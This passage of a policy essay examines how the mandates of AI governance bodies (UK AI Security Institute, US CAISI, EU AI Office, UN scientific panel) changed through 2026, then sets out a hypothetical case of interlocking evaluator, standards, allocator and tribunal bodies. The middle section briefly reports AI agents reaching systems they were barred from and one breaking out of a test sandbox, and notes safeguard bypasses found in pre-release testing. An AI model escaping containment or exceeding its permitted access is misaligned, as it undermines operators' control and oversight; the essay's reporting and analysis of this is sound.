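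A dispute over the domain ending .web tested the review. In 2016 a small company, Nu Dotco, bid $135 million at auction and won the right to run .web. Verisign, which runs .com, had secretly agreed to supply the money in return for control of .web afterward. Afilias, a competing bidder, complained to ICANN that this broke the auction rules. ICANN postponed a decision, and in June 2018 its staff moved ahead with a contract for Nu Dotco before making one. Afilias asked for a review that November.

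The panel ruled in May 2021 that ICANN had broken its bylaws, which commit it to apply its policies fairly and openly. It found that the staff should not have gone ahead while the complaint was undecided. Afilias also wanted the panel to cancel the sale, arguing that ICANN had a duty to promote competition, but the panel left that decision to ICANN's board. It also accepted that ICANN promotes competition by opening up new domain names, not by acting as an antitrust regulator.

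The panel thus enforced a procedural duty on staff but refused to make ICANN do the work of competition authorities. The arrangement also has weaknesses. The case took two and a half years, and only a company with a great deal at stake could afford it. The board later decided in Nu Dotco's favor, and Afilias's successor started another review in 2023. The bylaws also bar anyone from using the mission clause to challenge contracts that ICANN had signed by 2016, which protects any earlier growth.

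### End dates, spending bans and closed lists

A *sunset clause* ends a power or a body on a set date unless someone renews it. Those who want to keep it have to act, and its opponents don't have to go to court or prove wrongdoing.

The WHO's studies of nuclear war ended in 2020 when their mandate expired, according to *We need to end nuclear weapons before they end us* (2025), a Peace and Health Blog post by campaigners for the new resolution. The World Health Assembly had to hold a contested vote to restore the mandate. The Fed's crisis programs of 2020 also had end dates, which gave the Treasury Secretary a simple way to close them.

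A sunset clause can remove a body that is still needed, and its work may then go to a related one. When Russia blocked the renewal of the Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2017, the job of naming perpetrators in Syria passed to the OPCW, so the end date indirectly widened the OPCW's mandate. Legislatures can also ignore the date. The law authorizing the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, lapsed in 2013, but Congress kept funding the agency every year.

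A *spending ban* forbids an agency to use public money for a particular purpose. In 1996 Congress wrote into the CDC's budget that none of its money for injury prevention could be used to "advocate or promote gun control". It also moved $2.6 million, the amount the agency had spent on gun injuries the year before, to other research. The text still allowed research on guns, but the CDC nearly stopped funding it for two decades because officials did not want to risk a dispute. Congress clarified in 2018 that the research was allowed and began funding it again in the 2020 budget. The ban limited the agency's work more effectively than any court ruling in this area, partly because staff avoided far more than it prohibited.

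Enforcement of spending bans varies. Since 2014 Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. In 2016 a federal appeals court let defendants who had fully complied with state law use the ban to halt their prosecutions. But presidents can resist a ban. In 2011 the White House science office spent about $3,500 on talks with Chinese officials despite a ban on such meetings. Congress's auditors found that the office had broken the law, but the Justice Department advised that the ban interfered with the president's power over diplomacy, and the office accepted the advice.

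A closed list of tasks gives auditors and judges something definite to check an institution's work against, and it makes a new task visible because somebody has to add it to the list. The final item is often the weak point. The WHO's list ends with a general power like the library bylaw's "other services useful to residents", though in 1996 the International Court of Justice did not read that power so broadly that the rest of the list became meaningless. An institution can also combine listed powers to reach an unlisted result, as the Fed did in 2008 when it created companies and lent them money to buy assets.

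| Tool | Who can use it | What it tests | What happened in practice | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice opinion | UN organs and authorized agencies | Whether the charter gives or implies the power | The Court refused the WHO's question, 1996 | A majority that widened a mandate need not ask |
| Annulment by the EU's Court of Justice | Governments, EU institutions, people directly affected | Whether the treaties allow the power and law limits it | Judges upheld ESMA's power, 2014 | Loose conditions can pass |
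| German ultra vires review | German voters | Whether an EU body clearly exceeded its powers | Judges faulted the ECB's bond purchases, 2020 | The purchases continued |
| US review of statutes | Anyone with a concrete injury | Whether the law gives the power | Tariffs fell, 2026 | Broad wording; no injured plaintiff |
| Protection from dismissal | The dismissed official | Whether the president had good cause | Lost at the trade commission, kept at the Fed, 2026 | Secure officials can also expand a mandate |
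| ICANN's mission clause and review | Anyone materially harmed | Whether board or staff broke the bylaws | The panel faulted staff over .web, 2021 | Slow and expensive; exempts old contracts |
| Sunset clause | Anyone able to block renewal | Whether the principal still wants the work | WHO nuclear studies lapsed, 2020 | Needed work ends; legislatures ignore the date |
| Spending ban | The legislature, its auditors, sometimes defendants | What the money paid for | CDC gun research nearly stopped after 1996 | Staff avoid lawful work; executives resist |
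| Closed list of tasks | Whoever can go to court or set the budget | Whether the task is on the list | The WHO's list excluded legality, 1996 | A general last item; combined powers |

### Acts, timesheets and judicial restraint

Most of these tools require a specific, dated act. A court can annul a regulation, an order or a payment demand because someone issued it and someone else had to obey it. A gradual shift in staff time involves no such act. Suppose that a testing institute with 100 employees moves 30 of them, over two years, from testing models to drafting licensing rules that a ministry wants. The ministry is pleased, the institute's charter still mentions only testing, and the companies have received no order, so nobody has a loss that a court could remedy.

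In 1985 the Indian Health Service closed a program that treated disabled Native American children in the Southwest and moved its staff to a nationwide project. Families sued and lost in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Supreme Court held unanimously that when Congress gives an agency a lump sum, the agency decides how to divide it among lawful purposes, and courts cannot review the choice. The result could have been different if Congress had written the children's program into the budget law as a condition. EU law has a similar gap, since the Court of Justice annuls only acts that are meant to have legal effects.

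Spending bans and ICANN's review come closest to closing the gap because they apply to what staff do, but even they depend on records. An accountant can easily find a payment to an outside researcher, whereas an economist who spends one day a week on a forbidden subject appears in the accounts only as a salary. The IMF could not say how much time its staff spent on its newer subjects, so a ban on one of them would have been hard to enforce.

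Courts also hold back when they do review an act. Judges know less about bond markets than the ECB, so in *Gauweiler* and *Weiss* they looked for manifest errors instead of asking whether they agreed. Institutions can benefit from this, since a court may examine a new task less closely the more technical it looks. Annulment can also do damage. Cancelling ESMA's emergency power would have left the EU without a common response to a market panic. In Cook's case the majority settled the Fed's constitutional position partly because doubt about it would "leave the public in limbo". A charter with a broad goal also often gives judges no clear line to enforce. Disputes over the World Bank's mandate seldom reach a judge, which is why its own lawyers' opinions could redefine its ban on politics.

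Decided cases probably understate what the law achieves, because lawyers also stop plans before anyone sues. The advice on ESMA's new powers is a public example, but most such advice stays private, so nobody can count the expansions it prevented. The available evidence still suggests that legal review works best against a dramatic claim of power that clearly harms someone, such as a tariff, and worst against gradual growth that the institution's clients welcome.

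## What has happened to the mandates of AI institutions since 2023

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in early November 2023. The European Commission set up its AI Office early in 2024, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Courts have had little to do with these first AI institutions, mainly because most of them cannot issue orders, but governments have changed the institutions' mandates several times.

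### The British charter of 2023

The British institute's charter was a UK government policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which ministers presented to Parliament, so a minister could change it without a vote. The paper gave the institute's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute was to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. It was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and had no responsibility for release decisions. Companies would volunteer their models for testing.

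The institute had firm limits on its powers but loose limits on the subjects it could work on. It would perform its three functions "initially", and its evaluation topics were "likely to expand". Its mission to prevent surprise also ruled out little, since almost anything an AI system does could surprise somebody.

The paper kept safety work separate from promoting AI. The institute grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which had also looked for uses of AI in public services and worked to strengthen Britain's AI capabilities. Those two jobs stayed with the technology ministry, much as the US Congress had separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in 1974.

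### A new name and a shorter list of subjects

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee overseeing his department, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which the department would handle through other programs. He told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including openly published ones. He also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

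The letter combined a contraction of the mandate with a delegated expansion, but Kyle presented it to Parliament as hardly a change. In his written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Yet the 2023 paper had made societal impacts, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination, one of four priorities for early evaluations. Kyle may have accurately described how staff spent their time, in which case he cut the formal scope to match the work they were doing. But an auditor who started from his statement would conclude that the institute's mandate had never covered societal impacts.

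The cut was also smaller than it sounded, because the 2023 heading covered manipulation and persuasion as well as bias, and in mid-2026 the AI Security Institute still listed research on how AI could influence people's views. Its other research subjects included cyber misuse, the reliability of safeguards, whether AI systems behave as intended, and "societal resilience".

Critics disagreed about what had replaced the lost work. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* focused on the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, which it described as a turn toward defense uses of AI. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* found that many regulators dealt with some harms from AI but no single body coordinated them, so some people could not get redress. The institute had never handled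 complaints, so its withdrawal did not cause that gap, but it did mean that the state's best-equipped testers stopped looking for discrimination in the most advanced models.

### Access that a company can refuse

Ministers added subjects to the AI Security Institute's mandate but gave it no new powers. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would receive statutory powers. The reply was that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That October a member of the House of Lords asked about binding regulatory functions for the institute.

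The pressure grew in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports a Lords debate in which one member said that the institute had found ways around the model's safeguards before the launch, including a possible way to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. Anthropic released the model anyway. The member wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent launches, and the minister answered that it had tested the models beforehand. Both were describing the 2023 charter, under which the institute tests models and others decide how to act on the results.

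In September the institute also lost some of the testing. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model for the first time, although similar American organizations had access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI in future.

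Part of the institute's work stopped because a company with no authority over it declined to take part. The institute's formal scope was the same in September as in August, and no minister had ordered it to do less. By October 12 it was evaluating the latest generation of models, after what the government described as work with leading developers and the US government. That wording suggests the institute's access may now depend on the goodwill of the US government as well as that of the companies.

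In November a committee of MPs listed the institute's lack of a power of access as one of ten gaps in British law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a risk. The MPs wanted the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide how much risk society should accept, rather than the experts. In public, at least, legislators led the demand for more power, whereas Haas would have expected the testers to lead it. Ministers turned the legislators down for more than a year.

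### Incidents, standards and a second post

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute each reported that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had done things their operators never intended. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that all the incidents arose in testing or development. Agents had reached real-world systems they were not supposed to access, and one had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. In the institute's case, staff had deliberately enabled internet access. The institute stopped the activity, investigated, published the results and tightened its controls.

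Ministers then gave the institute more to do. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on October 12, announced work with the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defense agency, on how the country should respond to incidents involving AI agents. This gives the institute a role in planning responses but not in carrying them out. Narayan, the minister for AI, had already announced £115 million for two programs, one to build an incident response capability and the other on AI biosecurity, but he did not say the institute would run either.

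The new work is clearly delegated expansion, and it is sensible because few other officials know how AI agents behave. But the institute reported one of the incidents that prompted the planning, so it is now advising on how to deal with a kind of accident that it has had itself. Many countries avoid this problem in aviation by having a separate body investigate accidents.

The institute also moved toward setting standards. In a speech on the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) gave it "a significant role" in shaping a common understanding of technical standards. He compared the moment to 1833, when Parliament created four factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The institute, by contrast, has more than a hundred technical experts but no law to enforce. Seven weeks later,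 the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Prime Minister Andy Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

Haas's account predicts that a body chartered for testing will start to write standards, and the institute has done so. The 2023 paper mentioned only support for "greater standardisation" of evaluations. But ministers announced each step in public, and the standards are for governments to discuss. The public record does not show whether the institute's staff first suggested writing standards.

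Some of its leaders also advise the people who make policy. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) explains that she gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which leads the government's wider work on AI and is separate from the 2023 taskforce. The overlap is looser than it was, and it isn't mandate creep because the government approved it each time. But it leaves Britain without the buffer that Ho and colleagues wanted between the experts who assess a risk and the officials who act on it.

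Legislators have had some trouble overseeing the institute. In a September 2026 letter on the UK Parliament website, a committee complained that it had asked for a meeting with the institute in July, waited almost two months for a reply, and was then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. The institute appeared before MPs on October 13. At the same session, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), senior officials admitted that the government had still not decided how or when it would act on AI safety.

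### The directors' letter to the Prime Minister

On November 29, 2026, the institute's directors sent Burnham a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). He read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day and had the institute publish it that afternoon.

Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports the letter's measurements of the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete on its own. That length had been doubling every eight months. By February it was doubling in under five, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. The directors also went beyond these measurements, writing that they believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s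 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes them as finding "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Under its 2023 charter, the institute was to act as "an early warning system", so the letter falls within its mandate. Still, a forecast about the whole field requires more judgment than a test of one model, and this one had immediate political use. Burnham cited it when he called on other countries to "draw a line in the sand" and set out four principles for an international agreement.

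In the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham read out a sentence from the directors' letter saying it was highly uncertain whether AI could one day build better AI with no human involved. He then added, in his own words, that the prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters report in the Straits Times attributed that phrase to the letter, presenting a politician's judgment as an institute's finding. The inspectors who tested Syrian soil had a similar problem with readers who took a measurement as an accusation.

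The AI Security Institute also published a *Technical primer* that day on how companies use AI to build AI. It covers the evidence that governments need and "what actions developers could take". This advice again falls within the charter, because the 2023 paper allowed the institute to propose best practices. The charter is loose enough that it's hard to think of a publication about AI risk that would fall outside it.

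It is hard to tell from the institute's funding where its work is going. The institute had £66 million a year in mid-2026. The autumn Budget added £500 million for several purposes, including testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defense, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the government's announcement did not divide the sum among them.

### From safety institute to standards center

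The American institute's legal basis was even weaker in practice than the British one's. The Commerce Department created it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It wrote guidelines and, from August 2024, tested models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in its first year but did not pass a law establishing it. In October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits urged Congress to pass one, partly because a new president could otherwise close the institute at will. Bills to authorize it passed committees in both chambers but went no further that year.

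Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office in January 2025. The institute remained in place, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of the testing continued. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both governments' teams had access to its systems at various stages of development.

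Lutnick's announcement kept the focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks and added two tasks. CAISI was to assess foreign AI systems for security flaws and covert influence, and to represent American interests abroad against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The second task is advocacy. CAISI regulates nothing, so it has only part of the conflict that the old Atomic Energy Commission had in both promoting and regulating nuclear power. But a foreign government that receives a CAISI test result may reasonably ask whether it came from the agency's assessment work or its advocacy.

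In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan also asked CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and CAISI did so that autumn when it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The plan gave the American institute one kind of bias to study, five months after Kyle had removed bias from the subjects the British institute covers.

All these changes were delegated, though it is not obvious how they could have been otherwise. CAISI had no statute, so its mandate was whatever the Commerce Secretary announced, and nobody could argue that he had exceeded it. The groups that asked Congress for a law in 2024 were mostly worried that the institute would be abolished, but a law would also have given an auditor something to compare the new tasks with.

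### The power nobody had

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, calls the order's framework "voluntary". Under it, various agencies could inspect frontier models before their wide release, but the government gained no power to block one (The Irish Times, *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners*, 2026).

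Ten days after the order, the government wanted such a power. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, officials directed the company to deny access to foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, citing national security and a disputed flaw in the model's safeguards. Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for every customer. The directive relied on export control law, which governs the sale of sensitive technology abroad. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, who called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's purpose, partly because it cut off allies who needed the models for cyber defense.

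CAISI's mandate did not grow in this case. The government needed to stop a release, no institution had that job, and officials used the most readily available power. Chemical weapons inspectors took on the job of naming perpetrators in Syria for much the same reason, but member states voted on it first. By July, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) was criticizing the effect of such restrictions on safety institutes in other countries, which lost access to evidence that everyone needed.

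The administration has also declined to publish its AI security framework. Semafor reports that left-wing and right-wing organizations jointly asked for its release in September. Until the framework is public, outsiders cannot tell which agency has which task, or whether any agency has gone beyond its task.

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to fill the gap by statute, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

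| Proposal | Main sponsor | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | A regulator, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | One Republican backer so far | Government evaluators inside AI companies; developers' liability for harm to third parties from unintended actions; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

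All three would give the department that already houses CAISI both the job of evaluating models and the power to stop them. Companies could not turn testers away, as they can in Britain. But the people measuring a model's dangers would work for the department that has to justify blocking or releasing it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Union's AI Office is the only one of the four bodies that can already punish a company. It is part of the European Commission, which created it by decision in January 2024, after EU legislators had agreed on the AI Act but before they adopted it. The Act gives the Commission sole authority over the providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and the Commission exercises that authority through the AI Office.

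Legislators delegated the expansion of the Commission's mandate and fixed its timetable in advance. The providers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, on a date that had been public for two years. The Commission can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

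The Irish Times reported in June 2026 that the Commission had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, weeks before it had the power to compel any access. In September, Anthropic declined to give the British institute early access to Mythos 5.1. A company may well be more willing to cooperate with a body that will soon be able to fine it. But this is only one company, and there is no evidence that the Commission received Mythos 5.1 either.

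The AI Office's charter was never narrow. Its founding decision gave it the job of supporting innovation and the use of AI as well as preparing for enforcement, and it has separate units for research, uptake and compliance. It has always combined promoting a technology with regulating it, an arrangement that the US Congress ended for nuclear power. Nobody has yet shown that either role has influenced the other, but the enforcement powers are only four months old.

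The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act and took effect in July 2026, widened the AI Office's scope further. When a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office now supervises the system as well as the model, with exceptions in fields such as policing and border control. It also supervises AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities would otherwise have supervised both kinds of system. The same amendment delayed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 or later.

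The first argument about the limits of the Commission's powers concerns the summer's runaway agents. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contain and test their models, and some lawyers replied that the exemption covers such testing.

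The Commission can point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the Act's preamble says providers of the riskiest models should manage the dangers throughout a model's life. The first point is weaker than it looks, because the Act defines real-world testing as something a provider sets up to gather data, while these agents got out without anyone intending it. The Commission's position would be much stronger if the agents ran on models that were already on sale. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. If one ends in a fine, the company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul it, and judges would then decide for the first time how far an AI institution's mandate extends.

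### The UN panel and the objection to its existence

The General Assembly gave the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI the narrowest charter of the four. Its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, must produce one report a year that draws together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the panel may not deal with military uses. Governments discuss the findings in the separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026.

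Member states created the panel by consensus, but in February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's 40 candidates by a vote of 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate objected that the panel overreached the UN's mandate and that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

The United States made this complaint of overreach before the panel had written a report, so it was objecting to the UN dealing with AI at all, not to anything the panel had done. Careful wording about prescription would not have answered that objection. Chatham House argued before the first Dialogue that shared risks need some minimum of global governance, and that such governance was a "non-starter" without the United States and its AI companies.

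The wording of the AI panel's mandate comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where line-by-line government approval supports it. The AI panel has no such approval process. Its members write their own report and will have to decide for themselves when a finding has become advice. The largest AI power is already unconvinced that they should be writing anything.

Britain's AI Safety Institute was doing similar work before the UN took it up. The 2023 charter made it host of the secretariat for an international report on the state of AI science, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. That report, too, was to summarize existing research and make no policy recommendations. Two bodies now do much the same work, and one has its secretariat inside a national government.

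### How much three years can show

| Body | Change | Who decided | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Bias and free speech dropped, 2025 | Minister | Contraction |
| UK institute | Criminal misuse team; models from any country, 2025 | Minister | Delegated expansion |
| UK institute | No early access to Mythos 5.1, 2026 | Anthropic | Contraction in practice |
| UK institute | Planning for agent incidents; drafting standards, 2026 | Ministers | Delegated expansion |
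| CAISI | Foreign models; advocacy against foreign rules, 2025 | Commerce Secretary, White House | Delegated expansion |
| AI Office | Enforcement powers, 2026 | EU legislators | Delegated expansion |
| AI Office | Supervision of more AI systems, 2026 | EU legislators | Delegated expansion |
| UN panel | None | | |

The table contains no cases of mandate creep, but this does not mean there have been none. Its entries come almost entirely from letters, laws and press releases, which record what a principal has decided. Creep would appear first in how staff spend their time, and the bodies' public documents contain little information about that. Later documents are also unreliable on this question, as Kyle's account of what his institute had "always" done shows.

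It is also unclear what mandate creep would look like in the British and American bodies. The British mission to minimize surprise allows nearly any work on AI risk, and the American center has no statute, so it can exceed only its latest instructions. A minister who can rewrite the charter and is also the main client for the work can approve an expansion with one letter, so a staff initiative can become a ministerial order before anyone outside notices. The AI Office and the UN panel have firmer written mandates, so they will be better test cases.

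The record gives better evidence of who changes these mandates. In Britain and the United States, a new government renamed its predecessor's institute within about seven months of taking office and turned it further toward national security. This fits Liu's finding that organizations follow the priorities of whoever is in power, except that here the governments ordered the change. It does not fit Mitrany's expectation that the problem itself would determine the work, or the fear that experts will quietly accumulate power. So far, the British institute has instead ended up with more subjects to cover than in 2023 and less assured access to the models it exists to test.

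Three years is also very short by the standards of older institutions. The chemical weapons inspectors worked for 21 years before their members asked them to name perpetrators. The four AI bodies have existed for roughly ten years combined. At the rates Hooghe and colleagues measured, they would be expected to have gained about 0.2 new policy areas in total by now if their contracts were closed, and about two if they were open-ended. National agencies may behave differently from treaty organizations, and these estimates exclude new tasks within an old subject, such as standards or incident planning. Still, even if all four bodies were certain to outgrow their charters eventually, they could easily have shown no sign of it yet.

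## How resource and rights decisions would tie separate AI bodies together

No AI institution that governments have founded so far allocates scarce computing power or serves as a tribunal for people wronged by an AI system, but governments may come to want both. Either would be harder to keep separate from other institutions than a testing institute is, because deciding who gets scarce capacity, or whether a refusal was fair, usually means deciding part of a matter that belongs to another body.

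An *interlock* occurs when one body cannot decide its own question without settling part of another body's question. It can arise in a single case, even if the staff want only to finish their own work. Haas's spillover, by contrast, takes years and depends on officials, companies or governments who want an institution to do more.

### A hypothetical case

A hypothetical country limits AI data centers to a combined 2,000 megawatts of electricity, and its parliament gives four bodies one task each. An evaluator tests models. A standards body sets the thresholds models must meet. An allocator shares out the 2,000 megawatts. A tribunal hears complaints from anyone who believes an AI company or one of the other three bodies has violated their rights.

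A developer called Larch holds 200 megawatts, and its share is up for renewal. The evaluator tries 500 times to get Larch's newest model to help with an attack on a water supply. The model helps in 3 percent of the attempts, which is above the 2 percent the standard allows. The allocator renews only 120 megawatts and gives the other 80 to a competitor, whose model passed an easier version of the test a year earlier. Larch complains to the tribunal that it was treated unequally. It also closes its least profitable product, a live captioning service, and some of the 30,000 deaf people who relied on it file their own complaint.

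Nobody has overstepped a charter, yet the tribunal now has a case about a safety test, a threshold and 80 megawatts of electricity.

### The six pairs

| Pair | What the first needs from the second | What the second needs from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, standards body | The threshold, and how certain a failure must be | Evidence of what a test can measure |
| Evaluator, allocator | Computing power to run tests | A result to act on |
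| Evaluator, tribunal | Limits on using private data and withholding evidence | Whether the test was sound |
| Standards body, allocator | Little, unless it weighs the cost of its threshold | Which models qualify |
| Standards body, tribunal | What equal treatment requires of a threshold | Whether the threshold had a good reason |
| Allocator, tribunal | Whose claims come first | What a remedy would take from others |

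The evaluator cannot report a failure until another body decides how certain the result must be. A model that misbehaves exactly 2 percent of the time would, by chance, misbehave 15 or more times in 500 tries in about one of every twelve tests. Whether such a result counts as a failure depends on how parliament or the standards body wants to divide the risk of error between the public and the developer. The standards body also needs the evaluator, because it would be guessing if it chose a threshold that no test could measure. But they don't need each other at the same time, since the standards body can publish the threshold and the required certainty before anyone tests a model.

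The allocator can likewise wait for a test result and take it as given. But the evaluator also depends on the allocator, because its tests use computing power that counts toward the same cap, and the allocator could weaken testing by granting too little. Parliament can prevent this by reserving a fixed share of the cap for the evaluator.

The standards body can set its threshold without considering electricity, but once the allocator relies on that threshold, it becomes a rule for sharing out electricity. If the threshold had been 4 percent instead of 2, Larch would have kept its 80 megawatts. Companies will therefore lobby over the next revision as if it were a decision about electricity. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) points out that rules on computing power or data would affect almost every use of AI, because AI depends so heavily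 on both.

The pairs that include the tribunal are harder. Larch's lawyers ask to see the 500 attempts, and the evaluator refuses because the list would help an attacker. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar conflict in February 2025. An Austrian woman had failed an automated credit check for a phone contract, and the company that scored her refused to explain the result, citing trade secrets. The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation, and that a company relying on trade secrets must show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two interests. The tribunal could likewise read the attempts in private. It would still need someone who can judge whether a test is sound, and in a small field most of those people work for the evaluator.

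A body can also decide a privacy question while ruling on something else. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge hearing newspapers' copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs that users had asked it to delete. The users were not parties to the case.

The tribunal can keep its ruling on the standards body narrow. It can hold that Larch and its competitor must face the same version of the test, without ruling on the threshold. But if Larch argues that the 2 percent threshold is itself arbitrary, the tribunal has to either accept it or start making safety policy.

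Neither a timetable nor a narrow ruling keeps the allocator's decisions separate from the tribunal's. If the tribunal orders the allocator to return Larch's 80 megawatts, the allocator must take them from the competitor, which has done nothing wrong, or from another company. If the tribunal leaves the allocation alone because capacity is scarce, it accepts the allocator's view of what fairness requires. The allocator cannot leave fairness to the tribunal either, because any way of dividing 2,000 megawatts, whether by price, queue or safety record, favors some companies over others.

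The cap causes this difficulty, and South Africa's Constitutional Court has ruled on cases with and without a cap. In 1997 it refused to order dialysis for Thiagraj Soobramoney, who had kidney failure, because the public hospital in Durban had too few machines and reserved them for patients with better prospects. In 2002 it ordered the government to make nevirapine, which reduces the transmission of HIV from mother to child, more widely available in public hospitals. The manufacturer had offered the drug free for five years. The court overruled the government only in the case where the remedy would not have displaced other patients.

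The allocator never mentioned captions, and Larch chose which product to close, so a tribunal that found for the captioning users would also have to decide whether the allocator, Larch or both had wronged them. Anthropic's American customers were in a similar position in June 2026, when they lost access to the company's newest models because of an order about foreign nationals.

### Real disputes over chips and power

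Singapore has acted much like the hypothetical allocator. It paused new data centers in 2019, and in 2023 it divided about 80 megawatts of new capacity among four applicants, partly according to their energy efficiency. The United States tried something similar with chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped most countries' imports of advanced AI chips and given larger shares to companies that met security standards. Poland, a NATO ally, objected that it faced a cap while Germany did not. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule. One department had written both the security standards and the quotas, and a country that felt unfairly treated could complain only to that department.

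A dispute over the American power grid shows an interlock much more fully. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity, while states regulate retail sales and decide where power plants go. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, works under FERC's rules in all or part of 13 states. According to the law firm White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* (2026), PJM expects to host as much as 70 percent of future US data centers, and to see 30 gigawatts of new demand by 2030.

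PJM wanted to let new data centers connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to lose power first when the grid ran short (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC thought it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. Who should lose power first is a question for an allocator, but PJM's answer depended on whether data centers deserve different treatment from other customers, and on whether a grid operator or a state may decide that.

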